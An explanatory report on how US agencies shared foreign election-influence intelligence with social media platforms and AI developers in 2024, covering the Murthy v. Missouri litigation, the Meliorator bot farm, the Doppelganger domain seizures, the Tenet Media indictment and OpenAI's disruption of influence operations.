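# The Biden administration's election-security cooperation with AI and tech companies in 2024

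## Why did US agencies share election threats with tech companies, and why had they stopped by 2023?

In the months before the US presidential election of November 2024, federal agencies warned social media platforms, and to a lesser extent AI developers, about Russian, Iranian and Chinese attempts to influence the vote. They also issued public warnings. In September they seized 32 internet domains used by a Russian propaganda campaign called Doppelganger and imposed sanctions on people with ties to the Russian state broadcaster RT. The law treats these activities differently, though people often conflate them. Platforms could ignore an FBI tip, and public warnings required nothing of any company, but a court's seizure order was binding.

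Most of the effort concerned foreign malign influence, meaning covert, coercive or criminal activity by a foreign government or its proxies to sway another country's politics or public opinion. Election interference, by contrast, is an attempt to disrupt voting or vote counting, for instance by breaking into a voter registration database. A foreign-run fake news site that praises one candidate is malign influence but not election interference.

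The FBI investigated foreign malign influence and handled most of the contact with companies. It created its Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017 in response to Russia's operations around the 2016 election, and expanded its work to China, Iran and other states after the 2018 midterms. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, pooled the intelligence they collected. Its Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress established in December 2019, began work in September 2022. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helped the states, which run American elections, protect their election systems.

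### How the FBI's sharing worked

The fullest public account is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice's Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024). Up to 2016, the FBI and the large platforms had spoken mainly about fraud, terrorism and crimes against children. Once Russia's operation became public, the companies asked the FBI what had happened. At first, the FBI offered classified material that few company employees had the clearance to read, and the companies complained that it kept asking for information and gave none back. So in 2018 the FBI began sending them unclassified identifiers, such as handles, email addresses and IP addresses, for accounts that it tied to foreign actors, and asked for nothing in return.

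US agencies and tech companies exchanged information about election threats because each had information the other lacked. An intelligence agency might know who was behind an account from sources that no company has, while the company could see when the account's owner logged in and which other accounts looked connected to it. The inspector general calls this exchange the "intelligence sharing model."

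The process starts when an intelligence agency learns that a foreign actor is using certain accounts. The agency removes anything from its report that would expose its sources or methods, which officials call sanitization. One agency kept staff inside the FBI, at headquarters and in the field, partly to speed this up. The FBI then passes the unclassified remainder to the company. The company may choose to investigate, find related accounts and remove those that break its terms of service, or it may do nothing.

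If the company finds more, it can tell the FBI that further information exists and ask for a court order before releasing it. This is usually an order under section 2703(d) of the federal criminal code, which requires the FBI to offer specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. The FBI can use the order to get subscriber details, account logs and payment information, but it needs a search warrant for the content of messages. The logs may show that the same operator controls other accounts, which the FBI can then share as new leads. The only compulsory step is giving the company's records to the government. As officials described the process, companies are not required to take anything down.

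An Iranian operation during the 2020 election shows how this sharing worked. A video threatening American voters appeared online and seemed to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right American group. The FBI learned that Iranian nationals had made it. They had also sent voters threatening messages, using data from a hack of a state's voter website. The FBI obtained technical information that would help the platform find the video and passed it to the company, which found and removed the video. The FBI director and the director of national intelligence then announced at a press conference that Iranians were behind the threats. The Justice Department later charged two Iranian nationals with offenses including computer fraud and voter intimidation, and the Treasury sanctioned them. The inspector general's account describes the FBI giving the company information but mentions no order for the company's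 records. The case was legally easy because the Constitution does not protect the speech of foreigners acting abroad.

By then the exchange had become routine. After the 2018 midterms, the FBI held separate quarterly meetings with certain companies so that none had to discuss its weaknesses in front of competitors. In the three months before the 2020 election, it held 29 such meetings with 13 companies. On 13 October alone, it sent ten documents to six companies, seven of them about Iranian actors. From 27 October to 7 November, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security shared a channel on an encrypted messaging app with seven platforms.

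The Iranian documents listed account handles and hashtags that the FBI expected those actors to use. Handles are actor information, which identifies who runs an account, while hashtags are content information, which also includes the themes and posts an account spreads. FBI officials described their approach as actor-driven. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that this was generally true, but that the FBI also shared content information when it had intelligence that a foreign actor planned to push particular themes. Content information is more sensitive because foreign campaigns often amplify things that Americans are lawfully saying.

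The companies did not always act. One told the FBI it had done nothing with what it received, and another removed some of the accounts and kept others that had not broken its rules. This evidence is limited to records the FBI itself supplied for one three-month window and interviews with four companies that dealt with the FBI regularly. The inspector general did not examine the 2022 election. Smaller platforms are largely missing too, because the FBI's regular relationships were with companies around San Francisco, and its task force had been in only occasional contact with fewer than six companies elsewhere.

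The FBI had no written policy on sharing information about election threats with social media companies until February 2024. Before then, its staff relied on general rules about investigations and the First Amendment, which left the bureau poorly prepared to defend the practice when it was challenged in court.

### The lawsuit

The challenge grew largely out of the pandemic. In 2022 Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration. Five individuals joined the suit, including the owner of the Gateway Pundit website and two epidemiologists who had criticized lockdowns. The plaintiffs alleged that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19, the 2020 election and a news story about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the president's son. Lawyers call such informal pressure jawboning. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies,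 so the plaintiffs had to show that the platforms' moderation decisions were attributable to the government. Under Supreme Court precedent, that requires either coercion or encouragement so significant that the law treats the decision as the government's own.

Government lawyers replied that the companies made their own decisions. They also warned in a brief that an injunction would "significantly hinder" the government's work against foreign malign influence (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

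On 4 July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case proceeds. The order, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Judgment* (2023), covered the FBI, CISA, the White House and several other bodies, as well as named officials such as the head of the Foreign Influence Task Force and Elvis Chan, an FBI agent in San Francisco. It barred them from flagging posts to companies to urge the removal of protected speech, asking afterwards whether a company had removed the posts, or telling companies to look out for such posts. It explicitly allowed them to notify companies of "foreign attempts to influence elections" and of cyberattacks on election infrastructure, among other things.

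The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit narrowed the order on 8 September 2023 and replaced its opinion on 3 October. It held that the FBI had likely coerced the platforms into moderating content, and had likely encouraged them to do so by getting them to change their policies. The reasoning on coercion was fairly thin. The judges could not say that the FBI's messages were plainly threatening, but found that the companies could reasonably take its takedown requests as coercive because the FBI had authority over them. The Justice Department disagreed with that conclusion.

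The Fifth Circuit left CISA out of its injunction in September 2023 but put the agency back in that October. CISA had practiced "switchboarding", which meant forwarding posts that third parties had flagged to the platforms. Techdirt's *5th Circuit Continues To 5th Circuit* (2023) reproduced the new passage, in which the judges stressed that CISA officials had told platforms whether the flagged content was true or false, and concluded that the agency had likely "significantly encouraged" the platforms' decisions. Although the court also ruled against the FBI, it did not treat every briefing about foreign operations as censorship. The October opinion, *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023), found no evidence that the State Department's contacts with platforms had gone beyond explaining the "tools and techniques" of foreign actors.

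Later in October the Supreme Court suspended the injunction while it considered the case. On 26 June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it reversed the Fifth Circuit because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a real injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. A plaintiff who wants an injunction must also show that the injury is likely to happen in the future. The obstacle in this case was causation. If a platform would have removed a post under its own rules anyway, the user who wrote it cannot trace the loss to a government email. The six justices in the majority did not decide whether the FBI's conduct was lawful.

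The case went back to Louisiana, where in November 2024 Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence on standing. On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order saying the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights". The agencies being sued were now under a president who agreed with the plaintiffs. Two of the plaintiffs left the case to take jobs in the new administration, Jay Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health and Martin Kulldorff at the Department of Health and Human Services.

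The parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, and Doughty approved it two days later, as McFarland reported in *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars CISA, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. It also bars them from directing or vetoing the platforms' moderation decisions. The decree lasts ten years and protects only the plaintiffs' own posts. It does not restrict the FBI in this way, and it expressly allows agencies to give companies information that they "are free to use as they wish". It contains no admission about what happened under Biden.

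Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar who advises the legal group behind two of the plaintiffs, told McFarland that the decree was a win for them, even if Trump's election had driven it. He added that it would not bind other courts. The decree is very weak evidence about the FBI's election work, because by 2026 neither side wanted to defend that work. No court reached a final judgment on whether the sharing was lawful.

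### The pause and the restart

The FBI sent its regular written tips until June 2023 and stopped its meetings with companies that summer. The Justice Department attributed the suspension of the meetings to Doughty's injunction, although the injunction expressly allowed officials to tell companies about foreign attempts to influence elections. Officials were probably being cautious. A tip about a foreign account that was amplifying Americans' posts could look like a forbidden notice about protected speech, and the order named the officials who would have sent it. CISA, which the courts had enjoined in July, released in September and enjoined again in October, also broke off its contacts with platforms. Companies could still share information with the government, and in the fall of 2023 one told the FBI about several websites and accounts it had linked to a foreign operation.

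Accounts differ on when sharing resumed, partly because they describe different things. After the Supreme Court's stay in October 2023, the Justice Department began writing a procedure for sharing information with social media companies. In a letter of 12 July 2024, which the DOJ Office of the Inspector General printed with its findings, the department stated that the procedure took effect in early February 2024 and that the FBI had been "actively sharing" threat information under it since then. Press reports put the renewed outreach in March. Both dates could be right if the first contacts were few or took some weeks to become known.

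The regular meetings took longer to resume than the tips. In its July letter, the department said the FBI would resume the meetings "in the coming weeks", as part of a set of measures due by 31 August. For the first half of the election year, the companies received tips from the FBI without the regular meetings that had accompanied them in 2020. The *Murthy* decision cannot be why the tips started again, since it came more than four months after the new procedure. It did help to bring back the meetings, which the department promised to resume quickly in light of the ruling.

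## What did the FBI, ODNI and CISA share with platforms and AI developers in 2024?

The FBI's renewed contact with the platforms led to action against accounts linked to Russia in two cases in the summer of 2024. In July, X suspended accounts that the Justice Department had tied to RT and to the FSB, Russia's security service. In August, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed a Russian network after a tip from the FBI. The New York Times' *FBI resumes flagging foreign disinformation to social media giants* (2024) counted both as successes of the restored exchange, though the government did far more in the X case.

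### The fake accounts on X

On 9 July the Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts under a warrant. According to its affidavits, RT's leadership wanted ways to spread material beyond television, and an RT deputy editor-in-chief led work on software that could create and run fake accounts in bulk. In early 2023 an FSB officer set up a private intelligence organization with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members, who included RT employees, had access to the fake accounts.

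On the same day, the FBI, a US military cyber unit and agencies in Canada and the Netherlands issued an advisory to social media companies about the software, called Meliorator. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024) describes how operators worked from a control panel with one tab for "souls", the false identities, and another for "thoughts", the actions they would take. To make a soul, an operator picked an archetype, and the software filled in a matching location, political views and biography. Thoughts were scripts for posting, liking, commenting and reposting, which an operator could apply to one soul or a group.

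Some souls had full profiles with AI-generated photos, and these did most of the posting. Others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked posts. The most convincing ones drew on data collected from websites, built up followers and repeated disinformation that other accounts had already spread.

The domains mattered because X verifies new accounts by emailing a code to the address the user gives. The operators controlled both domains and ran their own mail server, so they received the codes directly, and their software read each one and returned it to X automatically. The software also gave each account an IP address that matched its invented owner's supposed location. By seizing the domains, the FBI cut off the email addresses behind the accounts.

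The Justice Department's examples of posts date from October and November 2023. They mostly concern the war in Ukraine, and no account in the examples told Americans how to vote. A supposed resident of Minneapolis posted a video of Vladimir Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as "gifts" from Russian forces. Another account replied to a candidate for federal office with a video of Putin justifying the war.

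The government used compulsion for the search, which a court authorized, and for the domain seizure, which did not depend on X's consent. But the Justice Department described the suspensions as voluntary. X had found and suspended "a significant number" of the accounts before the government acted, and it suspended the rest for breaking its terms of service. The New York Times wrote that X had closed 968 accounts, but that is the number the FBI searched. The number X closed because of the government's information is unknown.

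The advisory also gave other companies a list of internet addresses, mail servers and security certificates that the operators had used. Nearly all of this was actor information. Meliorator worked only on X as of June 2024, but the FBI and its partners found references to Facebook and Instagram in the code. They suggested that companies check whether a human runs each account, strengthen their verification and review accounts with suspicious browser identifiers. They also warned companies to investigate the listed addresses before blocking them.

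### The network on Facebook and Instagram

The FBI gave Meta a tip about "a small portion" of the activity, according to *Adversarial Threat Report*, Meta's security report for the second quarter (Franklin, Torrey and colleagues, 2024). Meta's investigators followed the tip to a network of 12 Facebook accounts, 32 Pages, five Groups and three Instagram accounts.

A social media management firm in Sri Lanka ran the part aimed at Ukraine and Poland, and a similar firm in Nepal ran the part aimed at the European Union and the United States. The firms posed as Ukrainian organizations and impersonated Western public figures, including some pro-Russia commentators. The English posts attacked Western aid to Ukraine. The Polish posts suggested that Poland's schools should teach Ukrainian language and history to help refugees, presumably to stir resentment. Meta linked both firms' activity to Ruposters,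 a Moscow news aggregator with a history of government-related contracts.

About 23,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and the operators had spent around $41,000 on advertising. Meta removed the network under its own rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior, which covers fake accounts that work together to mislead people, whatever they post. The case largely matched the intelligence-sharing model officials had described. Meta did not disclose what the tip contained.

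The FBI was one of several sources of leads. Franklin and colleagues described six newly removed networks, and this was the only one they traced to an FBI lead. Journalists at Le Monde prompted the investigation of another. Meta credited the other four to its own investigations, one of which grew out of an earlier report by a Georgian nonprofit. The network found through the FBI's lead was aimed primarily at Ukraine and much less at Americans, so both of the best-documented cases of 2024 had more to do with the war than with the presidential race.

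### Why AI developers mattered

ODNI published a series of election updates from July onwards. *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) covered generative AI and reported that Russia had produced the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Iranian actors had used AI to write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. China had used AI news anchors and invented profile pictures to inflame arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, but ODNI judged that it had not used AI in any specific operation to change the election's outcome.

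Officials called AI an "accelerant" of influence operations but had not seen it revolutionize them. An intelligence official told reporters that foreign adversaries were struggling with three obstacles, according to NBC News' *Russia, Iran and China are using AI in election interference efforts*. They had to get around the restrictions built into many AI tools without being detected, they lacked advanced models of their own, and they had to get their content to the people they wanted to influence.

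Disinformation often did not require AI. For example, US intelligence agencies concluded that Russian actors had staged a video in which a woman falsely claimed to be the victim of a hit-and-run by Vice President Kamala Harris.

AI developers were worth talking to because a foreign operator who uses a commercial chatbot has to send requests to the company that runs it. The company can refuse the requests, close the account and study what the operator was trying to make, often before any of it appears in public. A platform normally sees only the finished post. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that its models had repeatedly refused to produce what such operators wanted.

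OpenAI's experience also suggests that an operator who loses one AI tool can find another. In June 2024 it banned an operation it called A2Z, which used its models to write biographies and comments for fake accounts on X and Facebook, many of them praising Azerbaijan. The roughly 150 accounts OpenAI had identified stopped posting. Some started again in late August, and a few of their posts looked AI-written but had not come from OpenAI's models, according to the company's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024). Meliorator's developers had built their own software around a freely available program called Faker, so there was little that a commercial developer could refuse to provide.

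### What passed between the agencies and OpenAI

The government disclosed much less about its dealings with AI developers than about those with platforms. An ODNI official said in September that the agency's exchanges with AI companies covered adversaries' methods, authentication (whether a recording or image is genuine) and attribution (who made it). The exchanges seem to have involved general expertise more than lists of suspect accounts.

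The intelligence agencies could offer expertise in authenticating media. Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, told senators about a group that examined suspect foreign media with forensic tools from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and regularly consulted technical experts outside government (Haines, 2024, *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*). State and local officials could ask the group for help through the FBI if they suspected that a recording was fake and either broke the law or came from a foreign actor.

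Companies also shared information with the government. In June 2024 Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal threat investigator, briefed national security and intelligence officials in Washington on foreign misuse of ChatGPT. Some of the officials had printed out OpenAI's report on the subject and marked its key findings, according to a profile in the Sun Journal. Nimmo, who had made a career of tracking Russian propaganda, had joined OpenAI from Meta in February. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official who led OpenAI's national security policy work, accompanied him.

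The report that officials had marked up covered five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, including Doppelganger. Doppelganger's operators used ChatGPT to write comments in five languages, translate articles and turn news stories into Facebook posts. OpenAI said that none of the five operations had gained a meaningful audience through its models.

Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, told the paper that Nimmo had "certain incentives to downplay the impact" as an OpenAI employee. His caution is fair, but ODNI and Meta also concluded in 2024 that AI had made foreign operations somewhat more efficient without transforming them. OpenAI had only a handful of people investigating such operations full-time, far fewer than Meta, so it may have missed some that a bigger team would have found.

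In the summer of 2024, tech companies built on one another's findings about an Iranian operation known as Storm-2035, and the government appears in this case only as a recipient of information. Microsoft publicly identified some of the operation's websites in early August. OpenAI used that information to find ChatGPT accounts that were writing articles for five sites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative, and comments for about a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reports that the company banned the ChatGPT accounts and shared what it knew with "government, campaign, and industry stakeholders". Meta then connected the Instagram account to a 2021 Iranian campaign that had targeted Scotland.

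OpenAI's 2024 threat reports do not credit any US government agency with a tip. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, cited information sharing with Microsoft. For the influence operations it described in October, OpenAI credited Meta, Microsoft, researchers at Clemson, other public reporting or its own investigations. It also gave "the relevant authorities" technical details of a Russian operation that published articles on fake British and African news sites.

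In its October report, OpenAI credited tips in three hacking cases without naming their sources. In one case, a suspected Chinese group had sent malicious emails to OpenAI employees. The source's own security team had spotted the emails, and the security company Proofpoint supplied an image of one, so that tip probably came from industry. The other two cases concerned Iranian hackers, and those tips could have come from anyone. Agencies may also have passed on leads that OpenAI did not disclose, perhaps at their request. But Meta openly credited the FBI in the same summer, so it is less likely that OpenAI was concealing regular tips about election operations.

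### CISA and voting information

In January 2024, CISA published *Risk in Focus*, which gave election officials guidance on generative AI. The agency expected that AI would probably create no new risks to election infrastructure that year but might amplify existing ones. Experts had already been recommending many of the agency's suggested defenses for years.

The rest of CISA's work was mostly practical. *Opening Statement by CISA Director Jen Easterly*, delivered to the Senate Intelligence Committee in May, reported that since the start of 2023 the agency had conducted more than 340 cybersecurity and 520 physical security assessments and trained more than 9,000 people. It had also sponsored security clearances for more than 230 election officials and helped arrange classified briefings on foreign threats. The agency also ran a website that corrected rumors about how elections work.

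CISA's known work with AI developers concerned voting information. At the same hearing, Easterly said the agency was working directly with companies such as OpenAI and encouraging them to send users to pages run by the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members oversee elections in most states (Nextgov, *Cyber, intel chiefs confident in election security but AI-manipulated content poses challenges*, 2024). Two weeks later, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Makanju (2024), told Senator Mark Warner in a letter that, through a partnership with the association, ChatGPT now sent Americans to the CanIVote website when they asked where to vote. Makanju also mentioned contact with CISA for "sharing information and learning from the government", but gave no details.

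OpenAI expanded this work for the 2026 midterms. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes putting registration deadlines and polling places into ChatGPT's answers, using information from Democracy Works, and showing live vote counts from the Associated Press. OpenAI also added invisible watermarks to the images its tools produce, and offered makers of voting systems and state election authorities free access to models for finding weaknesses in their software. It mentioned state election officials and the federal Election Assistance Commission in these plans, but not the FBI, ODNI or CISA. It has kept publishing threat reports, including OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which covered scams that used ChatGPT to write more convincing messages.

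### Public warnings before the vote

The agencies shared some information by making it public. Haines said that when intelligence revealed a foreign operation against the election, the government notified the operation's targets, usually in private. Officials could disclose the operation publicly if that would make it less effective.

On 6 September, ODNI warned in its *Election Security Update* (2024) that China was trying to influence some races below the presidential level by focusing on candidates it saw as threats to its core interests. Later that month, the FBI, ODNI and CISA announced that Iranian hackers had emailed people associated with Joe Biden's campaign an excerpt from material stolen from Donald Trump's campaign (CISA, 2024).

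In late October the warnings became more specific. ODNI reported in its *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) that Russian actors had invented claims that Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, had broken the law earlier in his career. Analysts had found signs of manipulation in the media used to make the claims. ODNI also said it had no information that any foreign actor planned election interference, as opposed to influence.

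On 25 October, a joint statement from ODNI (2024), the FBI and CISA attributed to Russian actors a video that appeared to show someone ripping up ballots in Pennsylvania. Another joint statement (ODNI, 2024), on 4 November, the day before the election, described a Russian article that falsely accused officials in swing states of planning fraud. It also described a video of a fake interview about invented overseas ballots in Arizona, which the state's secretary of state had already refuted. The agencies warned that such material could incite violence against election officials and expected more of it after the polls closed. They advised voters to rely on state and local election officials for information, and did not ask platforms to remove anything.

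## What did the September 2024 domain seizures, charges and sanctions do?

On 4 September 2024, two months before the election, three US departments acted against Russian influence operations. The Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 internet domains and unsealed charges against two RT employees. The Treasury imposed sanctions on ten people and two organizations, and the State Department put new restrictions on Russian state media. American companies had to comply with the seizure orders and the sanctions, unlike the FBI's tips.

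### How Doppelganger worked

Most of what the government revealed about Doppelganger is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), which an FBI agent wrote. The FBI had obtained internal records of the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations firm that specializes in election campaigns. SDA worked with Structura, a technology company, and the nonprofit ANO Dialog. According to the agent, all three took direction from Sergei Kiriyenko, the first deputy chief of staff in Vladimir Putin's office.

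The evidence for Kiriyenko's role comes largely from notes that SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, took during at least 20 meetings at Russia's Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. The notes refer to "SVK", which the FBI read as Kiriyenko's initials, and record which propaganda ideas he liked. This inference is fairly safe, since few people with those initials could have given orders at such meetings.

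Doppelganger used two kinds of website. SDA and Structura copied real news sites, while ANO Dialog invented brands such as 50 States of Lie, which covered American scandals, and Holyland Herald, which posed as an Israeli news site. The same articles appeared on both kinds. Of the 32 domains in the warrant, 19 carried invented brands and 13 imitated existing outlets, only four of them American.

One of the four was washingtonpost[.]pm, a cybersquatted domain, meaning one registered to look like another organization's. It used The Washington Post's design and logo, and its articles carried the name and photograph of a real Post reporter. Its menus and other links led to the genuine site. FBI agents found six articles there, with a pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian slant. One, headlined "White House Miscalculated: Conflict with Ukraine Strengthens Russia", urged the Biden administration to make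 peace and move on. The agents searched the real newspaper's site for these articles and found none.

Visitors could see an article only by following its full link, because the domain name alone led to a blank page or an error. Search engines generally did not index the copied sites, so nearly all readers must have come through links that Doppelganger had placed. It put these links in paid advertisements and in comments from fake accounts posing as Americans. The FBI agent believed this arrangement helped hide from readers that they were not on a real news site. It probably also hid the site from investigators who checked suspicious domain names. The FBI had to use the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to find the articles.

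An invoice dated 18 December 2023 connected SDA to the fake newspaper. It was for translating six files whose names matched articles on washingtonpost[.]pm or on a fake Fox News site.

### AI and American voters

The FBI also obtained records from Meta with a warrant. The records tied Doppelganger to Facebook pages with names such as "CNN California" and "California BBC", which ran advertisements attacking American politicians. Some of the images and videos appeared to be AI-generated.

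OpenAI's records showed that Doppelganger had used five email addresses to sign up for the company's services. The accounts produced material for the multilingual site Recent Reliable News (RRN) and other sites. One of the five addresses shared browser cookies with 37 other email accounts, which suggests that the same people used them all. Almost all of the 37 had names matching Doppelganger's invented brands. The OpenAI accounts therefore helped the FBI show that supposedly independent news sites had a single operator.

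In the fall of 2023, SDA began developing the "Good Old U.S.A. Project", which aimed to persuade Americans that their government should deal with problems at home instead of spending money on Ukraine. The plan included specific messages for voters in six swing states. Another proposal called for 200 Twitter accounts, four in each state, with half held in reserve. SDA also planned campaigns in Mexico and Israel that it hoped would sway related communities in the United States.

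These documents are proposals, and a public relations firm has an incentive to promise its client more than it can deliver. The FBI had evidence of working websites, advertisements and AI accounts, but its description of the 200-account network came only from SDA's papers.

### The legal case for the seizures

Spreading propaganda is not in itself a crime in the United States, so prosecutors built their main case on how Doppelganger had paid for its web addresses. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act makes it a crime to willfully provide goods or services to a sanctioned person without a license from the Treasury. The Treasury had sanctioned Kiriyenko in March 2021. Three years later, *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2024) announced sanctions on SDA, Structura and the heads of both firms. None of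 them had a license. When their operatives leased a domain from an American company, they caused that company to serve a sanctioned person without knowing it.

The second step was money laundering. Under federal law, this includes not only hiding the proceeds of a crime but also sending money into the United States to promote certain crimes, such as sanctions violations, even if the money was obtained legally. On this theory, the operatives committed the offense when they paid for the domains from abroad. The government can take property involved in money laundering, and a judge can issue a seizure warrant on probable cause.

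The payments for the domains were small. In July 2023, for example, someone using a false identity leased rrn[.]media for $42.90 in cryptocurrency. The FBI traced the payments for many of the copied sites to an account belonging to a Russian money changer, who told US investigators that he did not know whose money he was moving.

Kiriyenko was under US sanctions throughout, so prosecutors could treat the domain leases as services to him. This helps to explain why the agent wrote so much about him. ANO Dialog, which ran the invented brands, was not under US sanctions until the day of the seizures, and Doppelganger's operators had leased many of the domains before the Treasury sanctioned SDA.

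Trademark law provided a second ground for seizing the domains that imitated The Washington Post, Fox News and the Forward, a Jewish American news outlet. Trafficking in goods or services under a counterfeit trademark that is likely to confuse people is a crime. This ground probably mattered most for washingtonpost[.]pm and forward[.]pw. A Finnish company had sold both names, and foreign organizations ran the .pm and .pw endings, so it is hard to see which American company had served a sanctioned person.

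The trademark argument also had a weakness, because the offense requires a motive of commercial advantage or financial gain and Doppelganger gave its articles away. But the law defines gain broadly, and the agent pointed out that SDA and Structura worked for Russian government clients, presumably for pay. Prosecutors filed the application under seal, so nobody could argue the other side.

Neither ground depends on the articles being false. In the case of rrn[.]media, the offense lay in who leased the domain and how they paid for it. The court therefore did not have to rule on whether political claims were true, which would have raised much harder First Amendment questions. This approach also fit the operation, since one SDA plan recommended "a minimum of fake news and a maximum of realistic information". But the theory would not reach an American who published the same articles on their own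 site, or a foreign operation with no sanctioned backer and no copied trademarks.

### The RT indictment

The criminal charges concerned a separate operation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company* accused Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva of secretly financing a Tennessee company that published political videos. Western governments had sanctioned RT after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and distributors had dropped it. According to the indictment, RT's editor-in-chief said that RT had then built an "entire empire of covert projects".

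CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* identified the company as Tenet Media. Between October 2023 and August 2024, RT sent Tenet about $9.7 million, nearly 90% of the company's bank deposits, through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. Notes on the transfers often described them as payments for electronics, and the note on one $318,800 transfer referred to an iPhone.

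Tenet hired well-known right-wing commentators. One contract offered $400,000 a month and a $100,000 signing bonus for four videos a week. Prosecutors treated the commentators as having been deceived by RT, and the commentators said they had not known where the money came from. Kalashnikov posed as an outside editor, while Afanasyeva gave staff instructions under invented names. After gunmen attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, she asked one of Tenet's founders to focus on a possible Ukrainian and US role in the attack.

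The charges were conspiracy to commit money laundering and conspiracy to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign principal to register with the government. As with the domains, prosecutors did not have to prove that anything in the videos was false. They acknowledged that the views in the videos were "not uniform".

The case has apparently made no progress since. *The Canadians Tied to a Russian Influence Scandal Are Back* (St. Denis, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has published no update on the prosecution and that the defendants are probably still in Russia. CJR's *The Battle for the American Mind* (2026) says the case "remains open but in paralysis". Prosecutors never charged Tenet's founders, Lauren Chen and Liam Donovan, although FBI agents searched their home and the couple had to leave the country. They returned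 in December 2025, and Chen thanked the Trump administration for its help.

### Sanctions, and what companies had to do

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action as Part of a U.S. Government Response* lists the ten people and two organizations that the department sanctioned on 4 September. Six of the people worked for RT, including its editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, and the two defendants in the Tenet case. The Treasury wrote that Anton Anisimov, a deputy editor-in-chief, also acted for the FSB. Three more belonged to or worked with RaHDit, a hacking group of current and former Russian intelligence officers. The tenth was Vladimir Tabak, the head of ANO Dialog. The two organizations were ANO Dialog and its subsidiary, Dialog Regions. The legal ground for nearly all the sanctions was that the person or organization acted for the Russian government or was under its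 control.

The Treasury alleged that in May 2024 Tabak and several Dialog Regions officials talked with Russian officials about creating bot accounts to spread misinformation about voting locations. Sending voters to the wrong place would go beyond influencing opinion and come much closer to election interference than anything on the Doppelganger sites.

The State Department designated the media group Rossiya Segodnya and five subsidiaries, including RT and Sputnik, as foreign missions, which treats them as arms of the Russian state. It also moved to restrict visas and offered up to $10 million for information about foreign interference in a US election. Meta banned RT from its platforms later that month.

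These measures placed very different duties on companies. The seizure warrant came with orders to registries, which manage domain endings such as .com, and registrars, which sell individual domain names. Each had to lock the domains and redirect them to FBI servers, where visitors would see a seizure notice. Two of the orders went to companies in Finland and Palau. An American warrant does not by itself bind a foreign company, so the US government would have needed the companies' cooperation or help from their governments.

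Every American person and company must obey sanctions, even without a court order. A bank that holds a sanctioned person's money must freeze it and report it, and a platform may not sell that person advertising. But a company can refuse only the customers it recognizes as sanctioned, and Doppelganger's operatives gave false names and addresses, including an address in Broken Bow, Nebraska.

The government's actions on 4 September did not require platforms to remove Tenet's videos. YouTube chose to close the company's channel and four others associated with Chen, as it might have done after an ordinary tip.

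### Did the measures work?

Doppelganger was back online within a day of the seizures. *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, identified twelve replacement sites. They had the same names as seized sites but different endings, such as .cc or .so, and published at about the same rate as before. All but one used Namecheap, an American company that had just received one of the seizure orders.

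The sites returned quickly because the FBI had redirected their domains but left the articles on Doppelganger's own servers, where they could reappear under new names. The replacements carried material dating back to March 2022. Still, the seizures must have caused some trouble, because every link that Doppelganger had placed in comments and advertisements now led to an FBI notice, and those links had been almost the only way to reach the copied newspapers. The replacements that DFRLab named were all invented brands, but copied newspapers may also have returned unnoticed, since their front pages show nothing.

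Nobody seems to have published a count of how many Americans read the seized sites, but the available evidence suggests that few did. DFRLab found no sign that the replacement sites were spreading widely on social media, partly because X had suspended many of the accounts that promoted them. In a planning document attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's affidavit, SDA itself called posting links to its own sites "ineffective" because platforms treated them as spam. If few people were reading the sites, the seizures could not have protected many voters.

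The measures do not appear to have deterred Russia either. FBI agents told a relative of Gambashidze in the United States about the March 2024 sanctions, and the relative confirmed that Gambashidze knew about them. Doppelganger's operatives kept renewing their American domains in May, June and July. ODNI's warnings showed that Russian actors were still producing fake videos about the election just before the vote.

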